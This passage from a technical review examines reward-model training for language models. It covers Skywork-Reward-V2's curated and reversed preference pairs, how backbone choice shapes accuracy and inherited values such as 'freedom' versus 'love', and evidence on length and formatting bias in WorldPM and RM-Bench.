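They also found that an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, after seeing 1.8% of the 16 million curated pairs, or about 290,000. They call this a "quality beats volume" result, but those 290,000 pairs came out of the whole pipeline, so producing them took more than labelling 290,000 pairs. The rest of the data also helped a great deal. INF-ORM averages 73.8 on the seven benchmarks, while the finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on all 26 million curated pairs, averages 85.8. The experiments support the claim that adding pairs is nearly useless without cleaning them, but they don't show that scale stops mattering once the pairs are clean.

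A second set of experiments measured how different parts of the first round of stage 1 affected the score. The seed model scored 71.0. Filtering new pairs with language models alone added 0.1 point. Human curation added 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar gold examples added another 0.9.

"Human curation" needs some unpacking, though. Liu and colleagues compared three ways for people to label:

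| What annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also the model-written notes | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and the full protocol | 74.2 |

People reading two answers without help added 0.4 points. That gain may not be real, because each group of labels covered a different subset of pairs, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the improvement came from giving people tools, several of which were language models, so the models that annotators consulted had some influence on the gold labels.

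The silver labels depend on language models more directly. When Liu and colleagues pooled all their labelling models into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, almost exactly the score of the Llama reward model they had trained. The pooled judge was better at identifying correct answers (87.8 against 80.0 on JudgeBench), while the reward model was better at predicting Arena votes (77.3 against 75.7). The pipeline therefore largely compresses the judgment of many large models into one small one, which Liu and colleagues themselves describe as distillation.

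### Training language models with the new reward models

Liu and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning. They compared a first-generation Skywork model, trained on the original 80,000 pairs, with a second-generation model of the same size, also built on Llama. The scores are averages over four chat benchmarks:

| Language model | Before reinforcement learning | With first-generation reward model | With second-generation reward model | Developer's own chat version |
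|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.2 | 31.6 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 51.2 |

The old reward model made Llama worse, and the new one made it slightly better than Meta's own chat version. The two reward models differ mainly in their preference data, so this is good evidence that the data made a practical difference. But this doesn't show whether curation or scale was responsible, because the new model had both better labels and over 300 times as many pairs. A third reward model, trained on 26 million uncurated pairs and used in the same way, would have settled that.

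### The same pairs on different backbones

Liu and colleagues trained seven models on the same 26 million pairs, using Llama and Qwen3 backbones. In an appendix, they report also training Gemma and Qwen2.5 backbones on the curated mixture.

| Backbone | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 |
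| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 |

Liu and colleagues take these results as a sign that data quality can make up for a weak backbone. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats INF-ORM on average (75.2 to 73.8) with about a fortieth of its parameters. But the backbone still matters a lot when the data is fixed. In the same table, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B score 6.5 points apart, even though they are the same size and learned from the same pairs. This gap is in accuracy and doesn't show whether the two models also differ in taste.

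The paper doesn't explain the gap. The appendix presents the extra backbones only to show that the data works across model families. Qwen3 is slightly ahead at around 3 to 4 billion parameters, so Llama doesn't have a general advantage. Gemma-2-9B also came close to Llama, which would be unexpected if a Llama-based reward model had filtered the data and kept the pairs that suit Llama best. Both Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trail, so the gap may come from a weakness in those models.

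Gemma-2-9B also allows a rough comparison of training data on the same backbone. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, trained the instruction-tuned version on Skywork's original 80,000 pairs and got an average of 66.9 on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues got 86.1 with the curated mixture. The two teams used different training settings, but a 19-point difference is hard to attribute to those. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B differ by about 10 points on the same test.

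### Reversing the discarded pairs

An experimental model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M has the highest score in the series, 88.6. Liu and colleagues trained it on the 26 million curated pairs and on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the discarded pairs. It scored 87.2 on PPE's checkable answers and 83.4 on JudgeBench, compared with 83.4 and 80.0 for the standard Llama model.

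If a good filter rejects a pair because its label looks wrong, the opposite label is probably right, and reversing it takes no extra work. The benefit depends on how good the filter is. In the stage 1 ablation, reversed pairs added 4 points by round 8 when human labels had guided the process, but only 0.3 when they hadn't.

Reversal also makes a biased filter more harmful. Wrongly discarding a short correct answer only removes one training example, but reversing the pair teaches the next model that the long wrong answer was better. If people would dispute 8% of reversals, as in the sample that Liu and colleagues checked, 14 million reversals would include about 1.1 million bad labels. These might be harmless if the errors are scattered, but might not be if they share the same bias. The benchmark scores suggest that the good reversals outweigh the bad ones on the things benchmarks measure.

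Liu and colleagues call the gain purely empirical and say they had no budget to verify the reversed pairs rigorously. They warn that some of the labels may be noisy or may fall outside what current benchmarks test. They also say that some discarded pairs were probably fine and that biases from the filtering models are unavoidable.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their data may not represent everyone's preferences. Annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own opinion, which makes labels more consistent but can leave out minority views. They also worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first. A single score may favour some kinds of answer over others where people legitimately differ, and the paper suggests personalized reward models as a remedy. Fully automatic curation did not give satisfactory results, though the team lacked the resources to run the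 newest reasoning models at scale.

### Reusing the data and reusing the weights

Few teams will repeat nine months of annotation, and stage 2 is also expensive. At the one cent per pair that Liu and colleagues assume in their budgeting advice, filtering 39 million pairs would cost nearly $400,000. Their example of a $50,000 budget leaves no money for stage 2. It is cheaper to train on Skywork's published pairs or start from its published weights. Either option can pass on label biases, but the weights also carry the effects of the backbone and of training on pairs the new developer has never seen.

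Reusing the pairs seems to be much more common. INF-ORM, the 70-billion-parameter model that Skywork-Reward-V2 overtook, started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and Liu and colleagues list it among the models trained on data from the first Skywork generation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes reward models built on ordinary Qwen2.5 backbones with 130,000 training pairs, including Skywork's 80,000. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) also draws some of its training data from those 80,000 pairs, for a reward model that writes out its evaluation. These examples are not evidence about what a preference checkpoint passes on.

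An older example, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, does reuse weights. It starts from Skywork's first-generation Llama reward model and has a new head that also estimates uncertainty. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, URM averages 69.9 and the Skywork model averages 70.1. URM gained a little on RewardBench and JudgeBench but lost 3.5 points on RMB. Starting from a strong reward model preserved its average accuracy here but did not improve it.

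For the second generation, published comparisons with an ordinary backbone are scarce. *RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, is the most useful one. It compares methods for estimating the uncertainty in reward models' scores. The researchers start each method from either plain Qwen3 or the Skywork-Reward-V2 version of Qwen3, fine-tune on one of three datasets (about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs), and test on RewardBench.

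Starting from Skywork consistently gave higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and correct. The researchers show these gains in charts, without exact figures. The advantage was largest for methods that freeze the backbone and train only a small head on top. On plain Qwen3, these methods did worse than those that also adjust the backbone. The researchers conclude that the choice of starting weights and the size of the model matter more than the choice of uncertainty method, and that most earlier work in the area would have done better to start from a reward model.

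The frozen-backbone result makes sense because a head on a frozen backbone can only use what is already in the backbone's internal vector, and Skywork's training had shaped that vector so that a single linear layer could predict an answer's quality from it. The same mechanism could pass on a bias. If length is also easy to extract from the vector, a new head can learn to give it less weight but can't remove it from the vector. The ETH researchers measured only accuracy and calibration (whether predicted probabilities match how often the model is right), so we can't tell from their experiments whether this happened.

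Their comparison probably also overstates the benefit of starting from the checkpoint. The 77,000-pair dataset is Skywork's own 80,000 pairs with the longest examples removed, and the SynPref pipeline began with that data. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 checkpoint scored 93.7% on RewardBench before any further fine-tuning. Some of its advantage over plain Qwen3 may therefore be accuracy it already had on this test, and it may have learned little from the new pairs. Wang and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about transfer, because forum votes are so different from the pairs they fine-tuned on.

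Many researchers use the Skywork models as they are. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes a rival method that needs no preference data, but calls the Skywork models the strongest public reward models of their size and type. It recommends a trained reward model when one matches the task, and its own method when tasks are arbitrary or keep changing.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored memories about them, reports one such mismatch. Without any further training, the Llama-based Skywork model picked the answer people preferred in 52.9% of 291 comparisons. Always guessing the more common choice would have scored 55.0%. When the model could see the memories, it picked the answer that drew on them 81% of the time, while people picked that answer 45% of the time. With the memories hidden, the model picked it only 20% of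 the time. Despite having been trained on 26 million curated pairs, the model seems to have rewarded any use of the supplied context, even where people found it unwelcome.

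## The case that starting weights carry their values through

Skywork's reward models differed in accuracy by backbone even when trained on the same preference pairs. In an ICLR 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues found that reward models' values also differ by backbone. Those built on Llama give relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma give relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Preference training narrowed the difference but often didn't remove it.

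### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then sorted the tokens by score. A Llama 3 model has about 128,000 tokens and a Gemma model about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. The method doesn't extend to longer answers, because Llama 3 has about 16 billion possible two-token answers.

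An alternative is to prompt a fine-tuned language model with the question and see which words it assigns the highest probability. When the 2025 team tried this, common sentence openings such as "The" and "A" tended to rank highest. Reward model scores gave clearer results, although they were also too high for frequent words.

The 2025 study covered ten reward models and found that those with the same backbone tended to rank tokens similarly. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom".

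### Ten public reward models

To find out whether this was more than an anecdote, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again, using 54 prompts and two word lists that psychologists use to study values. Half the prompts ask for the best thing and half for the worst, and their wording varies slightly, such as "of all time" in place of "ever".

The first list, the Big Two dictionary, sorts words into agency (the pursuit of individual goals) and communion (relationships with other people). It contains word roots, such as "win", which Christian and colleagues completed by hand because automatic completion produced unrelated words such as "winter" and "wing". For each model and prompt, they compared the median ranks of the agency and communion words.

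When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked agency words higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a moderate difference with a lot of overlap. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the favoured group would beat one from the other group about 61% of the time.

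The pattern reversed on prompts for the worst thing. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that each backbone just gives higher scores to words that are more familiar to it, because a familiar word should then score well on both kinds of prompt.

The second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. On negative prompts, the preference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so the ranking seems to reflect familiarity with the words more than approval.

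Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Since even the Llama models ranked more communion than agency words at the top, "Llama prefers freedom and Gemma prefers love" is also too strong a summary. Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer. The study establishes that reward models with different backbones disagree, but it doesn't measure which of them is further from what people think.

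Nine of the ten models use Skywork weights or Skywork data, so together they provide less evidence than ten separate models would. Three are Skywork's own. The Gemma model described by Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, starts from Skywork's Gemma reward model. The Hugging Face account that hosts it, nicolinho, also lists a version that starts from Skywork's Llama reward model. URM, the uncertainty model described earlier, starts from that Llama reward model too. The other three, called GRMs (Generalizable Reward Models), had a final round of training on Skywork's pairs.

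Because most of the models learned from versions of the same 80,000 pairs, differences in preference data are unlikely to explain the split between Llama and Gemma. Model size is harder to dismiss, since three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the backbones

If the reward models got these leanings from their backbones, the backbones should have them too. Christian and colleagues gave the same prompts to two ordinary language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured the probability each assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. They found the same split in these models and in the pretrained versions, which Google and Meta had not yet tuned to follow instructions. The split therefore doesn't come only from preference training in the backbone.

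They then compared the two language models in a way that puts the difference on the same footing as a reward. Rearranging the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the reward in terms of the trained model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and so doesn't affect the ranking. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if nobody made one from the other. With Gemma as $\pi_0$ and Llama as $\pi$, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is an implicit reward, and its favourite tokens can be ranked just like those of a real reward model.

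The raw log ratio has a practical problem. Suppose Gemma gives some junk token a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-7}$. Neither model would ever produce it, but the log ratio is 11.5. If "Freedom" goes from 10% in Gemma to 60% in Llama, which is a big change in behaviour, the log ratio is only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With $p$ for Gemma's probability and $q$ for Llama's, the weighted score is

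$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Now "Freedom" scores 0.63 and the junk token less than a millionth.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty", then tried eight formulas to see which could recover those words from the two models' probabilities. The weighted score was one of the two best, and they preferred it to the other because swapping the two models reverses the ranking.

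For the original prompt, "Freedom" ranked first among the 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share. "Love" ranked second to last, just above the asterisks that mark bold text. Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The consistency across sizes is impressive, but the weighting makes the result less surprising. A score weighted by probability picks out words that at least one of the models often gives. For a one-word question, it does little more than show that Llama tends to answer "Freedom" and Gemma tends to answer "Love". The effect could grow with size because larger models have stronger values, or just because they assign more probability to their top answer.

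It is unknown how the preference gets from the backbone into the reward model. The scalar head reads the internal vector after the answer, whereas the backbone's probability for "Love" comes from the vector before the answer. Both depend on the same weights, so inheritance is plausible, but Christian and colleagues say that explaining it will require tools that examine the network's internals.

### Training on identical pairs

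The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same pairs, loss and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 Skywork pairs, and another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

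In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then persisted. The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 50,000 pairs at 16 per step, before the models had gone through the dataset once. The rest of the first pass and all of the second made little difference.

An inherited preference may persist through reward-model training because the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts the model very little once it orders most pairs correctly.

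On the words whose scores changed most, the two models moved closer together. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

In the Unified Feedback runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the number of pairs grew, and Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset mattered little. The estimate is rough because every model made two passes through its data, so the 106,000-pair runs also had eight times as many updates as the 13,000-pair runs. The largest runs also used only an eighth of the Unified Feedback collection, which has about 850,000 pairs. Runs on the full collection would have been much better evidence about training at the scale of a preference checkpoint.

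In an exploratory appendix, Christian and colleagues used the same data to train reward models on a third backbone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These favoured communion even more than the Gemma models did. On the Skywork pairs, the gap between Qwen and the other backbones didn't narrow and may have widened, and it remained after 106,000 Unified Feedback pairs.

The gap in the Qwen result stays the same or grows, which suggests that the backbone also affects what a reward model learns from the pairs. If training gradually removed the backbone's values, the gap should shrink. The result also matters for WorldPM, whose backbones are all Qwen2.5 models, though the 3-billion-parameter version isn't among them.

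### How far single words can be trusted

Reward models learn from full answers, often several paragraphs long, and a single token is a strange thing to ask them to score. Some of the highest-scoring tokens in the Skywork runs are strange as well (the table merges variants that differ only in spacing or capitals):

| Backbone | Top tokens after 1,000 steps | Top tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | sonder, starlight, stardust | wonder, sonder, possibility |
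| Llama | imagination, curiosity, unlimited, satisfying | groot, LOVE, .SUCCESS, LIFE, imagination |
| Qwen | Instruction, Giving, Learning, Information, Understanding | ERCHANTABILITY, Create, Learning, help, Creators |

"ERCHANTABILITY" is most of the word "merchantability", which appears in the legal boilerplate of software licences. It's hard to read as a value, and the Llama model's second-highest-scoring word is "LOVE". The agency and communion result is sounder than a reading of the top of the list because it rests on averages over many words. But it doesn't follow that a Llama-based model would score a whole paragraph of advice higher for encouraging independence.

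Longer answers provide some evidence. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm from jailbreaking research to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and the 2026 paper reports that these follow the same qualitative patterns. Those answers are also artificial, since the algorithm searches for any string that gets an extreme score.

The 2026 study also did not use any of its reward models to train a language model. Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring tokens matter most for what a trained language model writes. That's right in theory, but in practice the KL penalty and the prompt also limit what the model can write, so the size of the effect on a chat assistant is unknown.

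The training method may have made the backbone's values look more durable than they are. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix with 3,000 rows and columns, a correction of the rank they used has 192,000 adjustable numbers instead of 9 million. Training all the weights allows the preference data to change the backbone more. The split among the ten public models, which other teams trained with their own methods, makes it unlikely that LoRA is the whole explanation.

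### From backbones to preference checkpoints

Christian and colleagues varied the backbone and kept the preference data fixed. Someone deciding whether to build on WorldPM would want to know whether values from its 15 million forum votes would survive later fine-tuning. The study doesn't test this, and its results on data quantity could support two quite different predictions.

On a reassuring reading, if about 100,000 preference pairs can mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, 15 million might erase it. A preference checkpoint would then carry less of its backbone's values than an ordinary reward model does.

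The other is that a closed gap means only that the backbones agree, and they may agree because both have taken on the dataset's values. Suppose a Llama model starts one point toward agency, a Gemma model starts one point toward communion, and the preference data leans three points toward agency. With enough training, both models end up three points toward agency. The gap has fallen from two points to zero, but both models now lean further than either did at the start. In the Skywork runs, the two models moved toward each other from opposite sides, so the data wasn't pulling both far in one direction, but StackExchange voters might have stronger leanings.

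If a checkpoint takes on such leanings, the controlled runs suggest that a small fine-tuning set won't remove them. WorldPM's smallest set is around half the size of the smallest that Christian and colleagues tried. The checkpoint may also get many of the fine-tuning pairs right from the start, in which case the loss would change it less than it would change a plain language model. This is an argument by analogy, though, and preferences learned from a few million votes may be easier to overwrite than those learned from trillions of words of pretraining.

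The GRMs come closest to a real case. Ray2333's model card *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* describes a reward model built by fine-tuning a general preference checkpoint on Skywork's pairs. Ray2333 reports that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma version was built the same way, and that the checkpoint for the Llama 3.2 3B version was trained on a public collection of about 700,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised RewardBench scores from 81.0 to 88.4 for the Gemma version and from 85.8 to 90.9 for the Llama 3.2 version.

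Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions of GRMs, even after training on more than 630,000 pairs. So the backbone's values can survive a preference checkpoint and a further round of fine-tuning. But the GRMs had a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that keeps the model able to generate text, and it may have preserved the backbone's values along with its language ability. Christian and colleagues say that separating the regularizer's effect from the backbone's would take more targeted experiments, such as training the same models without the regularizer.

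If the regularizer is responsible, the text-prediction loss that Askell and colleagues kept during preference pretraining may preserve the backbone in a similar way. Wang and colleagues describe no such loss for WorldPM, so its checkpoint may have kept less of Qwen's values and absorbed more of the voters'.

### Parallel work and the missing experiment

No independent team appears to have repeated the token search on newly trained reward models or published a rebuttal. The closest parallel is a study of language models, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, in which Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological test of politeness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options. The researchers used many such choices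 to estimate how much weight each model gives to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on two preference datasets, each with two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the two backbones still differed after that. As expected, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, made the models more informative, while Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness made them give more weight to kindness. But the researchers conclude that the choice of backbone may matter more than the choice of dataset or method.

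However, when they used reinforcement learning with a shared reward model, ArmoRM, all four combinations of backbone and dataset reached a similar balance between the informativeness and kindness that the speaker wants to project. With direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, Qwen and Llama still differed on this measure. A shared reward model may therefore pull different language models toward the same values, which would make the values that the reward model inherited more important.

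Christian and colleagues found that Qwen reward models favour words about relationships more than Llama ones do, but Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen language models generally give less weight to kindness than Llama models do. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first concerns single words and the second concerns polite remarks about cake. But they are a reason not to predict a model's behaviour from how it ranks single words.

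Neither study varies the preference checkpoint. Two others came close, but they measured accuracy rather than values. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of Llama 8B, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and after reinforcement learning. All of them beat the pretrained model, Meta's own instruction-tuned version did best, and specific abilities from the earlier training seemed to carry over. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared many starting models on one small preference dataset and found that earlier RLHF or preference optimization lowered scores on RewardBench's reasoning questions. So earlier preference training does affect the finished reward model's accuracy, sometimes for the worse.

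Three of the ten public models started from Skywork reward models, so their token rankings could show whether a derived model resembles its parent more than it resembles other models on the same backbone. But Christian and colleagues group the models only by backbone.

Skywork's second generation would allow a test at a much larger scale. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models, one built on Llama and two on Qwen3, to see how biases vary with the backbone. All three preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in front of it, so that bias, at least, occurs with both backbones. Fein and colleagues didn't test for agency and communion, but running the token search on the same models would show whether the gap between Llama and Qwen persists after training on 26 million pairs.

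## Whether more preference training removes the taste for length and formatting

Scoring a worse answer higher because it is longer is clearly an error, unlike a leaning toward "freedom" or "love". Length is also easy to count, so this bias is easier to measure than most. Wang and colleagues report that WorldPM relied less on length and formatting as training went on. If so, a preference checkpoint might weaken this bias instead of passing it on.

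### How style control works

Wang and colleagues describe an answer's style by its length in tokens and its counts of lists, headers and bold passages. To compare two answers, they divide the difference in each feature by the sum, then normalize the result. For example, comparing the length of a 300-token answer with that of a 100-token answer gives 200/400, or 0.5, before normalization.

Write $D$ for the difference between the reward model's two scores and $Z$ for the four style differences. The style-controlled difference is

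$$R = \alpha D + \beta^{\top} Z$$

A regression fits $\alpha$ and the four weights in $\beta$ so that $R$ best predicts the test set's labels under the Bradley–Terry loss. The uncontrolled version sets $\beta$ to zero.

This gives each model the style weights that help it most on that test, so it doesn't remove style from the reward model, despite the name. If a model scores long answers too highly, the weight on length can come out negative and cancel the excess. If the labellers prefer long answers and the model doesn't, the weight can come out positive and add that preference. Both adjustments improve the fit, so a gap between controlled and uncontrolled scores shows that the model and the labels differ on style, but not which favours it more.

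On Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels in RMB, the gap widened as WorldPM trained. On HelpSteer2, whose trained annotators follow guidelines, style control made little difference. Wang and colleagues think the model was becoming neutral about style while the voters and GPT-4 were not. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports counts consistent with this. In about 50,000 Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. On AlpacaEval, the answers GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, against 239 for the others, and 43% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 17% of the others.

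### What changed as WorldPM trained

For a more direct measurement, Wang and colleagues used held-out StackExchange pairs and the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether the model picks the first answer and whether the first answer is longer:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

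For example, $n_{10}$ is the number of pairs where the first variable is yes and the second is no, and a dot in a subscript means a total over both values. If each variable is yes half the time, phi equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the model picks the longer answer. A model that picks the longer answer 60% of the time therefore has a phi of 0.2.

Forum voters favoured longer answers and, less strongly, answers with more Markdown formatting. The models' choices correlated more strongly with both features than the votes did. These correlations tended to weaken with more training data and larger models, but Wang and colleagues describe the human correlation as consistently lower than the models'.

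Some excess over the voters' own preference for length is unavoidable. Suppose voters pick the longer answer 60% of the time and a model has only length to predict their votes from. Its best guess is always the longer answer, so its phi is 1, while the voters' is 0.2. As it learns other reasons for votes, its phi falls, even if it still adds the same number of points per token. In the earlier best-of-N example, length supplied 45% of the variance in the score. Doubling the spread of the quality term, with the length term unchanged, cuts that to 17%. This would help anyone optimizing against the score, but the length term would still be in the model, and it would matter more again if fine-tuning weakened the quality term.

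Wang and colleagues also split the held-out pairs by whether the chosen answer was the longer or the shorter one. Very early in training, the model got 82% of the longer-chosen pairs and 57% of the shorter-chosen pairs right. A model that always picked the longer answer would get 100% and 0%. After that, accuracy on the longer-chosen pairs stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the shorter-chosen pairs rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

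This is the best evidence in the paper that the model improved rather than just changed its length preference. A model that had started to prefer short answers would have gained on the second group and lost on the first. But these pairs come from the same forum as the training data, and the measurements don't cover the model after fine-tuning.

### What survives fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues don't report phi for the fine-tuned models. They do publish their scores with and without style control, and subtracting one from the other gives the size of the adjustment. The table shows that difference, in percentage points, after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs:

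| Test | 7B, plain Qwen2.5 | 7B, from WorldPM | 72B, plain Qwen2.5 | 72B, from WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias | 15.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 18.8 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 26.4 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| PPE, human votes | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

On the first three tests, which are adversarial, the style-control adjustment is mostly smaller for models built on the preference-trained checkpoint, often by half or more. Scores without style control can be very low. The 7B model built on plain Qwen2.5 got 51.9% on RM-Bench's chat questions, about the same as guessing, and the one built on WorldPM got 65.1%.

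The exception is RM-Bench chat at 72B, where the difference grows from 3.5 to 6.2 points. On a set of 258 pairs, that is an increase from 9 pairs to 16, so it could be noise. With the 800,000 RLHFlow pairs, the checkpoint still reduces the OffsetBias difference at 7B, from 9.9 points to 5.2, but at 72B the difference rises slightly, from 4.7 to 5.6. The checkpoint's effect on style thus fades with model size and with more fine-tuning data, much as the accuracy gains did.

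These differences are only indirect evidence of the finished models' biases. The regression is fitted separately for each model and test, and Wang and colleagues don't publish the regression weights, so a difference of 4 points could come from a bias toward longer answers or toward shorter ones. The difference also depends on the test's mix of long and short correct answers, and it can shrink just because the raw score is already close to 100%. The missing measurement would be simple to make, either by computing phi for the fine-tuned models or by having them score the same answer at several lengths.

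The same tables show that fine-tuning can weaken what a checkpoint has learned. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on both OffsetBias and RM-Bench chat. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 72B model kept its OffsetBias score (89.8% with style control) but got only 82.2% on RM-Bench chat. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts simple features and shifts the model toward whatever the fine-tuning data supports. If 7,000 pairs can partly undo a useful preference, they might also undo a harmful one, so a reward model is less certain to inherit its checkpoint's biases than the backbone experiments suggested. Developers also can't assume that a checkpoint's resistance to polished wrong answers will survive fine-tuning.

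### The same curated pairs, very different sensitivity to style

RM-Bench tests style more directly. It includes each answer in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions. The correct answer has the richer style in the easy condition, the styles match in the normal condition, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the hard condition. Wang and colleagues used only the benchmark's original answers, so WorldPM has no scores by condition. Liu and colleagues at Skywork report these scores for all their models.

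The last two columns are a rough attempt to separate a model's ability to recognize correct answers from its preference for richer style. Suppose the correct answer leads by $q$ on average when styles match, and a richer style adds $s$ to an answer's score, both measured in units of the random spread in score differences. If the differences are normally distributed, accuracy is $\Phi(q+s)$ in the easy condition and $\Phi(q-s)$ in the hard one, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Estimates from those two accuracies predict each accuracy in the normal condition to within 3 points.

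| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | $q$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first generation, Gemma-2-27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
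| Skywork-V2, Llama-3.1-8B, with reversed pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 1.75 | 0.23 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their data leads to "more debiased representations of preferences", and their Llama results support this. On the same 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, the first-generation Skywork model scored 49.3% in the hard condition and the second-generation model scored 86.5%. Reversing the pairs that the filters rejected raised the hard score by 7 points, which is also reassuring because it should have lowered the score if the filters had favoured long answers.

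The Qwen3-0.6B model was trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet it scores barely above chance when the wrong answer has the richer style. So even a very large, curated preference set doesn't remove the dependence on style by itself. Model size and backbone also matter. At 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 trails Llama by 5 points in the easy condition and 16 in the hard one.

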